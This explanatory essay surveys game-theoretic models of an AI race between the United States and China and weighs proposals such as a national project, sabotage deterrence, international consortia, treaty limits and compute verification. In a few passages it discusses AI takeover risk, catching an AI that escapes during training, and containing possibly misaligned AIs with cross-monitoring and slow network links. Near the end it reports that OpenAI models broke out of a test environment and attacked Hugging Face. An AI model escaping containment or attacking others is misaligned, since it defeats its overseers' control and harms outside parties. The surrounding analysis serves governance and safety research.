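A state in a real race can slow down for a month, see what its rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this. Two players each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and a player's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more capable player is above that threshold, both players face a hazard, which is a chance of disaster per unit of time. The hazard can grow as capability rises further above the threshold. It continues during a pause because the dangerous systems still exist.

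Each player's income grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. A disaster ends both incomes for good. A player that falls behind still earns something, so in this model disaster is always worse than defeat.

If both players race, their incomes grow at α − β. If both keep to the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their incomes grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no danger. Pacing therefore lowers their growth rate by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and they do better by pacing if the hazard of a race exceeds this reduction. Since the hazard may change during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the changing hazard does.

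A player that slows down alone pays more. It gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth and gets nothing back, whereas in a joint slowdown it regains (1 − *g*)β because its rival has slowed too. These two costs separate the three regions of the model. Suppose that time is in years, *g* is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Only racing |
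| Between the two costs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

A hazard of 0.1 means a chance of about 9.5% a year, and a hazard of 0.25 means about 22%. In the equilibria here, each player's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold, and neither could gain by changing its plan at any point.

If the hazard is a constant 0.15 at any distance above the safety threshold and the players discount future income by 30% a year, pacing from the threshold is worth five times a player's current annual income, and racing is worth four times. Both players would be better off pacing, and pacing is an equilibrium, because a player that speeds up sees its rival do the same at once and gets only the value of a race. But racing is also an equilibrium. A player that slows down against a rival that will race regardless loses ground, and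 if the two were level, it doesn't avoid the danger either, since its rival is still pushing ahead. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

Faster safety research can rule out racing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15. Progress on safety therefore reduces the danger at each level of capability and also means that each rival gives up less by slowing down, even without an agreement between them. The effect is weaker when the hazard grows steadily from zero as capability gets further ahead of safety. In that case, racing can still be an equilibrium even if safety research nearly keeps up with a full race.

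The players will slow down only if they also start near the safety threshold. If safety is too far behind, they would rather race than accept the danger and lost growth of a long pause. With the figures above, two evenly matched players will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about a year. If today's systems are already several years ahead of what anyone can make safe, there is much less hope of a slowdown than the model's three regions suggest.

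Racing is not safe even where it is the only equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.09, both players prefer to race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 59%. They accept this risk because they care only about their own discounted income. Fudenberg and Koh note that players who also cared about harm to everyone else would find it easier to slow down.

The paper models profit-maximising firms, though it suggests the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A rival's progress probably hurts a state more than it hurts a firm, which would mean a higher β. If β is 0.45 instead of 0.3, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.025, while the upper one stays at 0.25. Two hostile states would then gain from a joint slowdown at much lower levels of danger, but they could also get stuck in a race over a wider range of danger levels.

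### What secrecy does to a joint slowdown

Developers often use their best AI systems internally before anyone outside knows what the systems can do. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by keeping each new capability hidden for a fixed period before its owner deploys it. A player can then secretly break a joint slowdown and gain a lead before its rival finds out.

Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on the lag. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other figures as before, the lag can be no more than about 22 months. With a hazard of 0.11, the limit is only four months. If the lag were six months at that lower hazard, both players would still do better if both paced than if both raced, but pacing wouldn't be an equilibrium because each would do better still by racing in secret while the other paced. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag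 is.

Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview for about six weeks before its launch, which is within either limit. A secret government project might keep a model hidden for longer than the limits allow. The calculation also understates the risk of secrecy, because it assumes that a hidden model poses no risk until its owner deploys it. The danger may begin as soon as staff use the model, while the rival is still unaware of it.

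In the one-shot models, a state that learned its rival was close behind could become less careful. In models that run over time, the same knowledge helps, because a player that can see its rival speed up can respond, and the rival knows this in advance. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay in seeing a speed-up by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. The rivals might both want this, since each needs the other to believe that it isn't cheating.

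### When one side is about to win

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a player that is behind keeps earning. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead models two players who are close to deploying AGI, where the first to deploy takes almost everything. The "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, comes from this model.

Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the damage a disaster does to each player, and π the chance that the AGI works as intended. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are:

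- π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the player that deploys
- −(1 − π)*D* for the player that waits while its rival deploys

The term (1 − π)*D* is in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player prefers to deploy whenever *V* is larger than *I*/π, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and π is 80%. Deploying is better than letting the rival deploy if *V* is above 12.5, but it has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above 62.5. The suicide region lies between these two values. If *V* is 40, a player expects to lose 18 by deploying and 40 by letting the rival deploy. A worse disaster widens the region, since doubling *D* to 400 raises the upper threshold to 112.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5.

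The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. If neither deployed in the example, each would get 0, which is better than losing 18. A player that trusted its rival to wait would wait too, so this is a trust dilemma in which each player already assumes the other won't wait. Tan acknowledges that his model covers a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the choice of whether to start one. The two results are compatible because fear of a disaster can keep rivals from entering a race but won't stop a player who is sure that the other is about to finish.

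Tan also shows how good intentions can make this worse. Suppose each player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of working but its rival's has only a 70% chance. Waiting then means an expected loss of 60 instead of 40. Each player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, to keep the other from deploying, and the more it feared a disaster, the more it would want to go first. Any government or company that considers itself the responsible one could reason this way, and so could its rival.

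One remedy is to share the prize. If the loser in the original example could count on about 44% of it, neither player would deploy until deploying was worthwhile for the two of them together. But a state that had just won complete dominance could refuse to share it. Another remedy is a financial penalty for deploying an uncertified system. Its ideal size is twice the damage of a global catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much as security. Two rival states also have no authority above them to collect it.

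### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can avoid this problem by compensating its rival with technology before winning the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader and a laggard who make discoveries at random. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Either state's research can also cause accidents that harm both.

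Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, which produces transformative AI. If either side breaks the deal, both resume racing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader gets a certain victory. Both have fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives designs that have already worked.

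Whether two rivals will agree to slow down depends on how far apart they are. A laggard that is nearly level would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is far ahead may see no reason to make concessions. In one numerical example, an agreement works only when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard prefers to race if the gap is one, and the leader prefers to race if it is three or more. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If those advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without an agreement.

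Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. In the same example, lowering the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 leaves no gap at which the two agree. A laggard with less to lose would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to offer it. In the one-shot models, by contrast, greater enmity always makes the players less careful. Here the players can bargain, and when the stakes are higher, the leader will concede more to avoid a race it could lose.

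Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can work less well than sharing technology with it. Under a payment deal, the gap grows with every discovery, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

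The pact doesn't always need good monitoring. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can research in secret but sometimes has no reason to, for instance when transformative AI is likely to be many discoveries away or when accidents are frequent and costly. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work too, but the deal collapses if the leader happens to have nothing new to share when a discovery is due.

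A pact of this kind between the United States and China would turn the two-nation race into a single national project whose rival had agreed to stay behind. China would accept that America gets to AGI first, in return for technology and fewer accidents. It would have no protection once America had won, because threatening to resume the race would no longer work. It is also unclear whether a gap of five to nine months is the right size, because the model measures the gap in discoveries and nobody knows how many discoveries to expect in a month. The model also assumes that sharing older technology leaves the gap unchanged, but AI systems help to build their successors, so a laggard that was secretly still racing could use the shared technology to catch up.

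## The case for and against a single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would also offer China technology in return for restraint, but only once the United States was clearly going to win. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that an earlier deal would be unstable, because a few months' lead could be decisive and either side could gain one by secretly breaking the agreement. He wants the United States and its allies to pull far ahead instead, which he thinks requires a single government-directed project.

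His next essay, *The Project*, describes what this might look like. The leading American companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would deal with the project much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. He expected this to happen by 2027 or 2028. A congressional commission called for something similar in 2024. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is that such a project is coming whether or not it is a good idea, but he also gives reasons to want one.

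### A lead that somebody can spend

Aschenbrenner worries most about the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. He thinks the United States would rush through this period if it led China by two months. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months in the middle to check that its systems were under control, or move much of its compute from capability research to safety research.

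A merged project could pause for the length of the American lead over China, which no single American company can do without being overtaken by a domestic competitor. Suppose one company is a month ahead of its nearest American competitor and seven months ahead of China. If it pauses for longer than a month, the competitor overtakes it, but a merged project could pause for all seven. This is probably the best argument for a merger, and it holds even if merging doesn't lengthen the lead at all.

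Regulation could have the same effect if it made every company pause together, but Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could move fast enough. In his example, safety tests give ambiguous results, and somebody has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then spies report that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead with it. He thinks such decisions need a chain of command, though he isn't confident that a government project would make them well.

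The American lead is probably five to nine months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 through tighter export controls and action against copying, without merging its developers. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, several American developers share the frontier and the lead is still growing in 2028. The scenario describes American systems spreading quickly through the world economy, rather than developers holding models back for tests. A long lead therefore doesn't require a single project or guarantee that anyone will slow down.

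A lead also disappears if the rival steals the model. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models, because adequate security would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, isolated workplaces and guarded data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up such a project, asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

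### Draws from an urn

Another argument for a single project is that more attempts at AGI mean more chances of catastrophe, even if nobody is in a hurry. Proponents compare each attempt to a draw from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs. They want one project to draw once, inspect the result carefully and, before drawing again, use any safe AI for safety research that makes the next draw more likely to be safe.

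The argument depends on the claim that attack is easier than defence. People are easy to kill and blackmail, so an AI might need far fewer resources to overpower humanity than another AI would need to protect humanity. In that case, a safe AI that arrives three months before a dangerous one wouldn't help much.

Defenders of several projects answer that one good apple could save the bunch. A responsible company might discover how to make advanced AI safe and share the method, or produce such clear evidence of danger that everyone else became more careful. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of making its AI safe. The risk of catastrophe then depends on which side is right:

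| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous AI is enough for a catastrophe | 60% | 99% |
| One safe AI is enough to prevent it | 60% | 8% |

Real cases will fall somewhere between these rows. Critics of the good-apple view say that companies have so far mostly kept commercially useful safety work to themselves, and that sharing a real solution would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors. Some defenders of the view think several projects are safer now, but concede that a single one could be safer once AI can design weapons that would end the world. Aschenbrenner wants the merger early, because a government that steps in at the last minute would have no time to fix security or learn what it was managing.

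### What a merger would change

In their note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question nearly every step of the argument that a single project would reduce racing. Teams inside a merged project could still race each other. Regulation could also reduce racing between separate companies, so a merger should be compared with well-regulated competition, and its advantage over that may be small. Some readers replied that rules strict enough to work would have to settle who trains which models, when and by what methods, and that this already amounts to centralisation. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralisation" only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The distinction matters because regulated companies would remain separate and could expose each other's abuses.

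The effect on speed is uncertain too. Pooled compute should make AGI arrive sooner, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. One reader of the note blamed centralised funding for decades of slow progress in nuclear fusion, and another replied that fusion had lacked the right materials.

China could respond to a merged project by speeding up, and Hadshar and Davidson think it would also try harder and sooner to steal the model. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more money for protecting them. However, it might also have more staff and buildings than the separate companies combined, and any employee could leak secrets. The government could instead secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. Critics doubt that it would do this well, since a thief needs to steal from only the weakest company. If a thief has a 50%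 chance of success against one project, each of three companies would have to limit the thief's chance to about 21% to keep the overall risk the same, assuming that the attempts are independent. If the chance were 33% at each company, the thief would succeed at least once 70% of the time.

A merger would improve security but also give China a stronger motive to steal the model, so Hadshar and Davidson can't say whether it would make Chinese theft more or less likely. They are more optimistic about keeping the model from terrorists and smaller states, which would face the same stronger defences but are less capable than China, and whose motive to steal wouldn't increase as much.

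Their most damaging point against treating a lead as a buffer is that if the government justifies the merger as a way to beat China, it will find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Aschenbrenner writes that whoever runs the project will have "to build AGI, and to build it fast". He also wants that person to keep the systems under control, but a leader whom politicians judge by speed may not feel free to give up six months of the lead.

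Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover. It would end racing among Western companies, which regulation could handle anyway, but it would intensify the race with China. They tentatively oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. They name several ways they could be wrong. China might lack the compute to respond, or perhaps only a single project can be made secure. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between the two.

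Some replies to the note are hard to dismiss. One is that concentrated power is a worry only if people still control the AI, so it counts for less the more likely they are to lose control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended) below 10%, and haven't modelled how a higher figure would change their conclusion. Another reply is that they compare the arrangements on the same date, when a merged project might already have a more capable model. Most of the dangers depend on capability, so it would be fairer to compare the two at the same level of capability. Incompetent leadership is a risk under either arrangement. One careless chief executive among several companies can still do great harm, and if the government appoints the wrong person to run a single project, there is nobody better to take the lead.

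### One project to train, many firms to sell

An intermediate proposal would centralise only the most dangerous work. One project would do all the pre-training, test the models for catastrophic risks, and do any further training those tasks required. The law would bar it from every other activity, including selling products and lobbying. More than five companies would then adapt its models, test them for particular uses and compete to sell them. Forethought gives a version of this plan as one way to limit a merged project's power. Its version would require the project to share models nearly as good as its best with those companies.

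Companies in the United States would then no longer race to train ever larger models, but customers could still choose between suppliers. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its profits to influence elections. But whoever decides which companies get access would still have a great deal of power, and a government could quietly use it to favour its friends.

The plan reduces the risk of loss of control less than it first appears to. The project could still build AI agents that do AI research, which is the activity most likely to set off an intelligence explosion, and those agents would work inside the project before any outside company received the model. The companies might find flaws in the finished model, but too late to catch an AI that had escaped during development. To catch an escape in time, outside inspectors would need access during training. Competition with China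 would also still press the project to hurry.

Another option is to keep several projects and require each to get permission from a central body before it trains a much more capable model. This would let the government slow all the projects at once without giving one organisation the only advanced AI, but it would need regulators who could keep up with the projects' work.

### How a rival could answer with sabotage

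China might sabotage an American project instead of trying to catch up with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would have strong reason to do so, because the United States could either lose control of a superintelligence, endangering everyone, or keep control and have China at its mercy. The best-known version of a single project, a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, would be visible to satellites and easy to attack.

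They expect this threat to produce a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side knows that the other will disable any project that comes close to dominance. The attacks would escalate in steps:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- secretly stealing models or spoiling training runs
- openly hacking data centres or the power plants that supply them
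- striking those sites with missiles or other weapons
- attacking many data centres at once or threatening targets unrelated to AI

Moving the computers underground would stop few of these attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and bribed insiders could still get in, and a rival could strike before the site was finished.

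Sabotage might deter a race because a state gains nothing from a project that its rival will wreck. Superintelligence would come later, and states might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues single out the "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research on their successors. They think a full-speed recursion would likely lead to loss of control, so deterring it would reduce the narrow safety risk as well as the risk of domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas racers try to slow only their rivals.

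MAIM has to work differently from nuclear deterrence, as a comparison in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where *I* is the cost of the attack, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. If *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and π is 10%, the prize must exceed 1,900, and doubling *D* to 400 raises this to 3,700. In the paper's model of an AGI race, a bigger disaster doesn't restrain either side in this way, because the loser can't retaliate once the winner dominates everything. The threat of sabotage gets round the problem by coming earlier, while the loser can still act.

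Acting earlier requires knowing how close the rival is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states can know this. First, states can easily count chips and data centres, but not the better algorithms that also drive progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Second, a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Third, the work is spread over many labs. Fourth, spying can itself provoke a crisis or help the spy's own country race. A state may lose everything if it misses a breakthrough, or start a war if it mistakes an ordinary cloud-computing project for a superintelligence. Each side may then want to strike first because it expects the other to attack.

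A merger would make China less likely to miss a breakthrough, because one project is easier to watch than a dozen companies. But if Washington had announced that the project's purpose was dominance, Beijing would have reason to read every ambiguous sign as a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any superintelligence race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They recommend inspections, agreed warnings and talks about which activities would trigger an attack. Their reply is a fair defence of their proposals, but it also strengthens the case against a national project that openly seeks dominance, because the project itself would create the danger of war.

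Hendrycks and Khoja also answer an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. The objection is that the threat of sabotage may give a determined racer no reason to stop, because the state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence could still push such a state towards less risky methods and make it spend resources on protection. Those effects fall far short of preventing a race. The threat could even reduce testing time, because a state that expects an attack on its project has a reason to finish quickly and to let few outsiders see the work.

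Other critics doubt that a state would have reason to sabotage its rival's project, or time to do it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one, and that most projections have it lasting months or years. That would leave time for sabotage, but only if a state noticed that the recursion had begun.

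Researchers also disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want both countries to leave their data centres exposed, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to preserve nuclear deterrence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become more resilient, so that neither side expects a decisive advantage from reaching AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became secure against hackers but not against missiles, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which are more likely to start a war.

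An American project could also provoke China into racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, announcing a merger could turn a commercial competition into a race between the two governments.

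### Concentrated power as a separate cost

A single project could reduce the risk of loss of control and still be a bad choice, because a small group might use an obedient superintelligence to take permanent power. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies are the greater danger. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and constitutional limits have restrained American governments for centuries. The public doesn't rely on competing private arsenals to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check, and he sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently. He also wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's top officials.

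One of the restraints Leopold Aschenbrenner relies on is that generals can refuse illegal orders. But *The Free World Must Prevail* warns that if China won, robotic soldiers and police would obey a dictator perfectly and end the threat of coups and uprisings. An American president with the same machines would need no more cooperation from generals than a Chinese one, and institutions that have worked for centuries have always depended on large numbers of people being able to refuse.

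Hadshar and Davidson add that rivals give a company a reason to sell its best systems widely and to show that they serve the public. A merged project could promise to do the same, but its leaders could later change the policy without losing customers to a competitor. It would probably also be closer to the White House, because fewer projects would share the president's attention. Having several projects isn't complete protection, though, because they could collude or one could pull far ahead.

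Whether a merger is worth the added risk of dictatorship depends on how likely AI takeover is. Suppose a merger removes a quarter of the takeover risk, and that a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as a takeover. If the takeover risk is 8%, the merger removes two percentage points of it, and is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than four points. If the takeover risk is 40%, the merger removes ten points, which could justify an increase of up to 20. People who agree about a merger's effects could therefore still disagree about whether to have one, because they estimate the takeover risk differently.

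### When one project is safer

Leaving aside the danger of abuse, a merger reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it adds more testing time than the rival's response takes away. Suppose the American lead is seven months and pooling compute extends it to 12. If the project's leaders spend half of that on tests, they get six months of testing. If China responds by merging its own developers and gains four months, the lead falls to eight months and testing to four. Separate companies that all had to spend half of the original lead on tests would get three and a half months, so the merger would add two weeks of testing, or none if China stole the model.

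A single project would therefore first need a large lead, and the current lead is well short of the two years Aschenbrenner has in mind. Even if its leaders wanted to pause, they could do so only briefly before losing that lead.

The project's leaders would also have to be willing to use their lead to pause. A government could make this more likely by deciding, before the project began, how long a pause would last and which test results would trigger it. Both would be harder to agree on once the leaders could see a decisive advantage only months away.

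The condition least likely to hold is that the rival doesn't respond. China's shortage of compute limits how much it could gain by speeding up, but theft and sabotage take far less compute than training a frontier model. The United States also couldn't easily hide a project of this size. A large lead would give an American project time to be careful, but it would also give China a reason to attack the project, because China would be less able to win the race and more afraid of losing it. The project would be safest if China had agreed to it beforehand, and China would be unlikely to agree without some say in how it was run.

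## Designs for a multilateral project or an agreed pace

A multilateral design gives other states some say over AGI. States could put all frontier work in one joint laboratory, buy shares in a consortium that one state leads, or keep their own developers and agree on a limit. The choice affects who owns the AI, who can stop a dangerous training run, and whether anyone outside the arrangement may keep building.

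### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. The United States and China could launch it with a few supporters, but any state could join and share the benefits. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a fixed size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs and would deny chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

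The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and look for designs they could prove safe. They would raise capability slowly if they succeeded and stop if they didn't. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let the laboratory do this research without getting drawn into a race.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify a voting rule, although it could decide how careful the laboratory is. Suppose a new model gives ambiguous test results, and the American and Chinese governors disagree about whether to continue training. Training would stop if both countries had to approve continuing, but go on if both had to approve a pause. Requiring both to approve every increase in capability would be much safer, though either could then hold up the project to win concessions on something else.

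### A consortium that America controls

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) bases its design on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. American allies could therefore block some US plans, though they could never outvote the United States.

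MacAskill gives the details in a later Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project, the other founders would own 15% between them, and other countries and companies would own the rest. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote. Existing developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic would build the AI under contract, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

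The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or changing the basic aims its developers give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five other founders, and any four of them could block it. The note's examples of major decisions don't include starting or pausing a training run, so the United States might be able to make that decision alone, even though it matters most for loss of control.

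MacAskill's design also guards against an American takeover of the project. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock it. An ally could use a kill switch to halt a reckless training run, but this drastic step might end the project.

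The consortium would probably make AGI arrive sooner, since it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts an earlier date in return for a lead large enough to let the consortium stop and start development at crucial points. As with a single national project, this works only if the leaders use their lead for safety.

### Separate projects under a common limit

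An agreed limit on AI development would leave each country's developers where they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress before AI could automate AI research. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of extinction from AI. The United States and China would form the council that runs the agreement, and each would have a veto. Other countries would sign the treaty, and powerful ones might later join the council.

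The draft sorts new training runs by the number of operations. The last column shows how long a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025:

| Operations | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years |

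Within 120 days, every country would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than those 16 and open it to inspection. The ban would cover some models that are already old, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models but retrain them only slightly.

A limit on operations weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would reach the level of ability that takes 10²⁴ today, and 16 unmonitored chips could complete that run in a week. They therefore want to ban research on better frontier algorithms too. The halt could last decades, until alignment researchers had a record of success and broadly agreed on which methods worked.

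The best-known alternative would slow progress instead of stopping it. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes "Plan A", a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

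Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, and a summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describe these steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
3. All new training pauses while they negotiate.
4. Training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms.
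5. In the early 2030s, companies train better models up to a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate.
6. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts. Those AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres until people trust them enough to go further, around 2040.

Plan A relies on AIs to help solve alignment, though those AIs may themselves be misaligned. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs could do this quickly, or that anyone could be sure of controlling them. Plan A would try to contain them by having AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and by making the data centres' connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Plan A's data centres would have much stronger defences than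 that environment, but they would also have to hold much more capable AIs.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a government that took superintelligence seriously would take over its AI companies. That would leave two national projects under one shared limit, which would make inspections simpler but remove the competing companies that Plan A would keep.

### What inspectors would have to check

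The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things a government might want to confirm, including how a developer trained a model and which safety tests it ran. To enforce a limit, inspectors would have to check chips, how they are used, and research.

Verification would start with the chips. The size and power use of the largest data centres make them hard to hide, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images as an independent check on what companies report. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sales records, surprise inspections and whistleblowers would help with smaller sites. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC,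 makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. China's own chip industry makes this tracking less reliable.

Inspectors would then have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an old one. A 2026 report by IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes four methods:

- Meters outside the chips could record power use, which gives clues about the type of work.
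- Secure features inside the chips could confirm how their owner was using them.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work and compare the results.
- A trusted AI could examine secret material, report only whether the operator had broken the rules, and then have its memory wiped.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* builds on the third method. Devices on the network cables capture the data passing through them. The operator commits to a record of this data, for instance by handing over a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Inspectors then choose random samples and have them rerun in an isolated facility. This design doesn't require a chip that both countries trust.

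Inspectors can detect violations by rechecking a small sample of a data centre's computations. If they recheck one in 1,000, an operator that runs 3,000 forbidden computations has a 95% chance of getting caught, and a large training run would involve far more than 3,000. But the method covers only data centres that the inspectors know about.

Research would be the hardest to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors could also look for new methods in approved training runs. These measures would not reliably detect a small team that kept a new method secret.

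### What would stay hidden, and what a rival would learn

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need about 67 times as long for any task as it would with all its chips. A job that took three months on all its chips would take almost 17 years on the hidden ones. But a single training run may need only a fraction of a country's chips. If a run needed a tenth of them for three months, the hidden chips could finish it in 20 months.

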